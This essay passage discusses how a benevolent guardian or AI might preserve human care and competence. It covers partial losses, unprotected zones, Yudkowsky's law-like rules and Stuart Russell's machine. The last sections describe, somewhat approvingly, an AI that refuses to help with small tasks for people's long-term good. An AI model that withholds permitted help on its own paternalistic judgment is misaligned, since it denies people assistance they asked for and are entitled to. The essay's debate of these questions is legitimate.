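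A guardian could keep people careful by leaving them with a small part of every loss. Suppose a person bears the first 20 of a loss of 100 and the guardian covers the rest. On the first curve, if she considers only her average loss, she takes 1.4 units of care, has a 25% chance of an accident and expects to lose 5. She would take the same care if the guardian covered the whole loss but only 80% of the time, chosen at random. But she would then have a 5% chance of losing the full 100, the same chance as with no protector, whereas under the first arrangement she never loses more than 20. Small losses that are certain to follow an accident therefore encourage care better than constructive ambiguity does. They work less well for disasters that can't happen in part, and even a small war would kill people who had done nothing to cause it.

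A protector could also limit where it helps. Bostrom briefly mentions zones without utopia's protection, where a climber who fell would die. Astral Codex Ten likes the idea but raises the case of a climber who lies in a crevasse, regrets her choice and begs for rescue. If the guardian saves her, later climbers will expect the same, and if it doesn't, it has to watch her die. Agreeing on a safe word beforehand would make clear what she had consented to, but it would also bring back the protection she went there to escape.

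In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky proposes a world with better rules and no further meddling. He takes the idea from courts, which follow precedent even when a later judge might know better, so that people can predict the law and plan around it. People deal with gravity by learning how it works and building aeroplanes that fly, not by praying to it. If a guardian worked like a law of nature, for example by making large explosions impossible, people would have no reason to beg it for exceptions and would be less likely to misjudge what it would do.

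Stable rules wouldn't end risk compensation, because people would still rely on the protector. The rules might also be hard to keep simple. A rule against oppression would need constant interpretation, unlike a rule against explosions above a certain size. A reader objected that rules against the harms we care about might be so complicated that applying them would take intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that judges' decisions are complicated too, but people can predict them because judges think much as they do. He conceded that something smarter than humans would be harder to predict.

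In an 80,000 Hours interview, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Stuart Russell proposes a machine whose only purpose is to satisfy human preferences. Since people don't want to become feeble in the long run, it would sometimes refuse to help, as a parent eventually stops tying a child's shoelaces. Russell estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, mostly because they had to, and he fears that education could decay quickly once the need for it disappeared. He points to E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", in which a machine looks after everyone and people do little except give and listen to lectures. The machine eventually breaks down and the people who depend on it die, but Russell considers their loss of purpose a disaster in its own right.

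Russell's machine avoids much of the Samaritan's dilemma because it can refuse to help with small tasks, as a parent might refuse to tie a child's shoelaces. The child will trip once or twice and then learn, and she can still count on her parent to catch her if she runs into the road. This resembles the secure base in studies of babies, where the mother stayed close and left the playing to the child. With adults, it is harder to say which tasks they should be left to do themselves. One woman may want to learn to repair her own car, while her neighbour may never want to think about cars again. The machine is supposed to learn such preferences from how people behave, but someone who always accepts help may be acting on what is convenient today rather than on what she would want to be able to do in twenty years.
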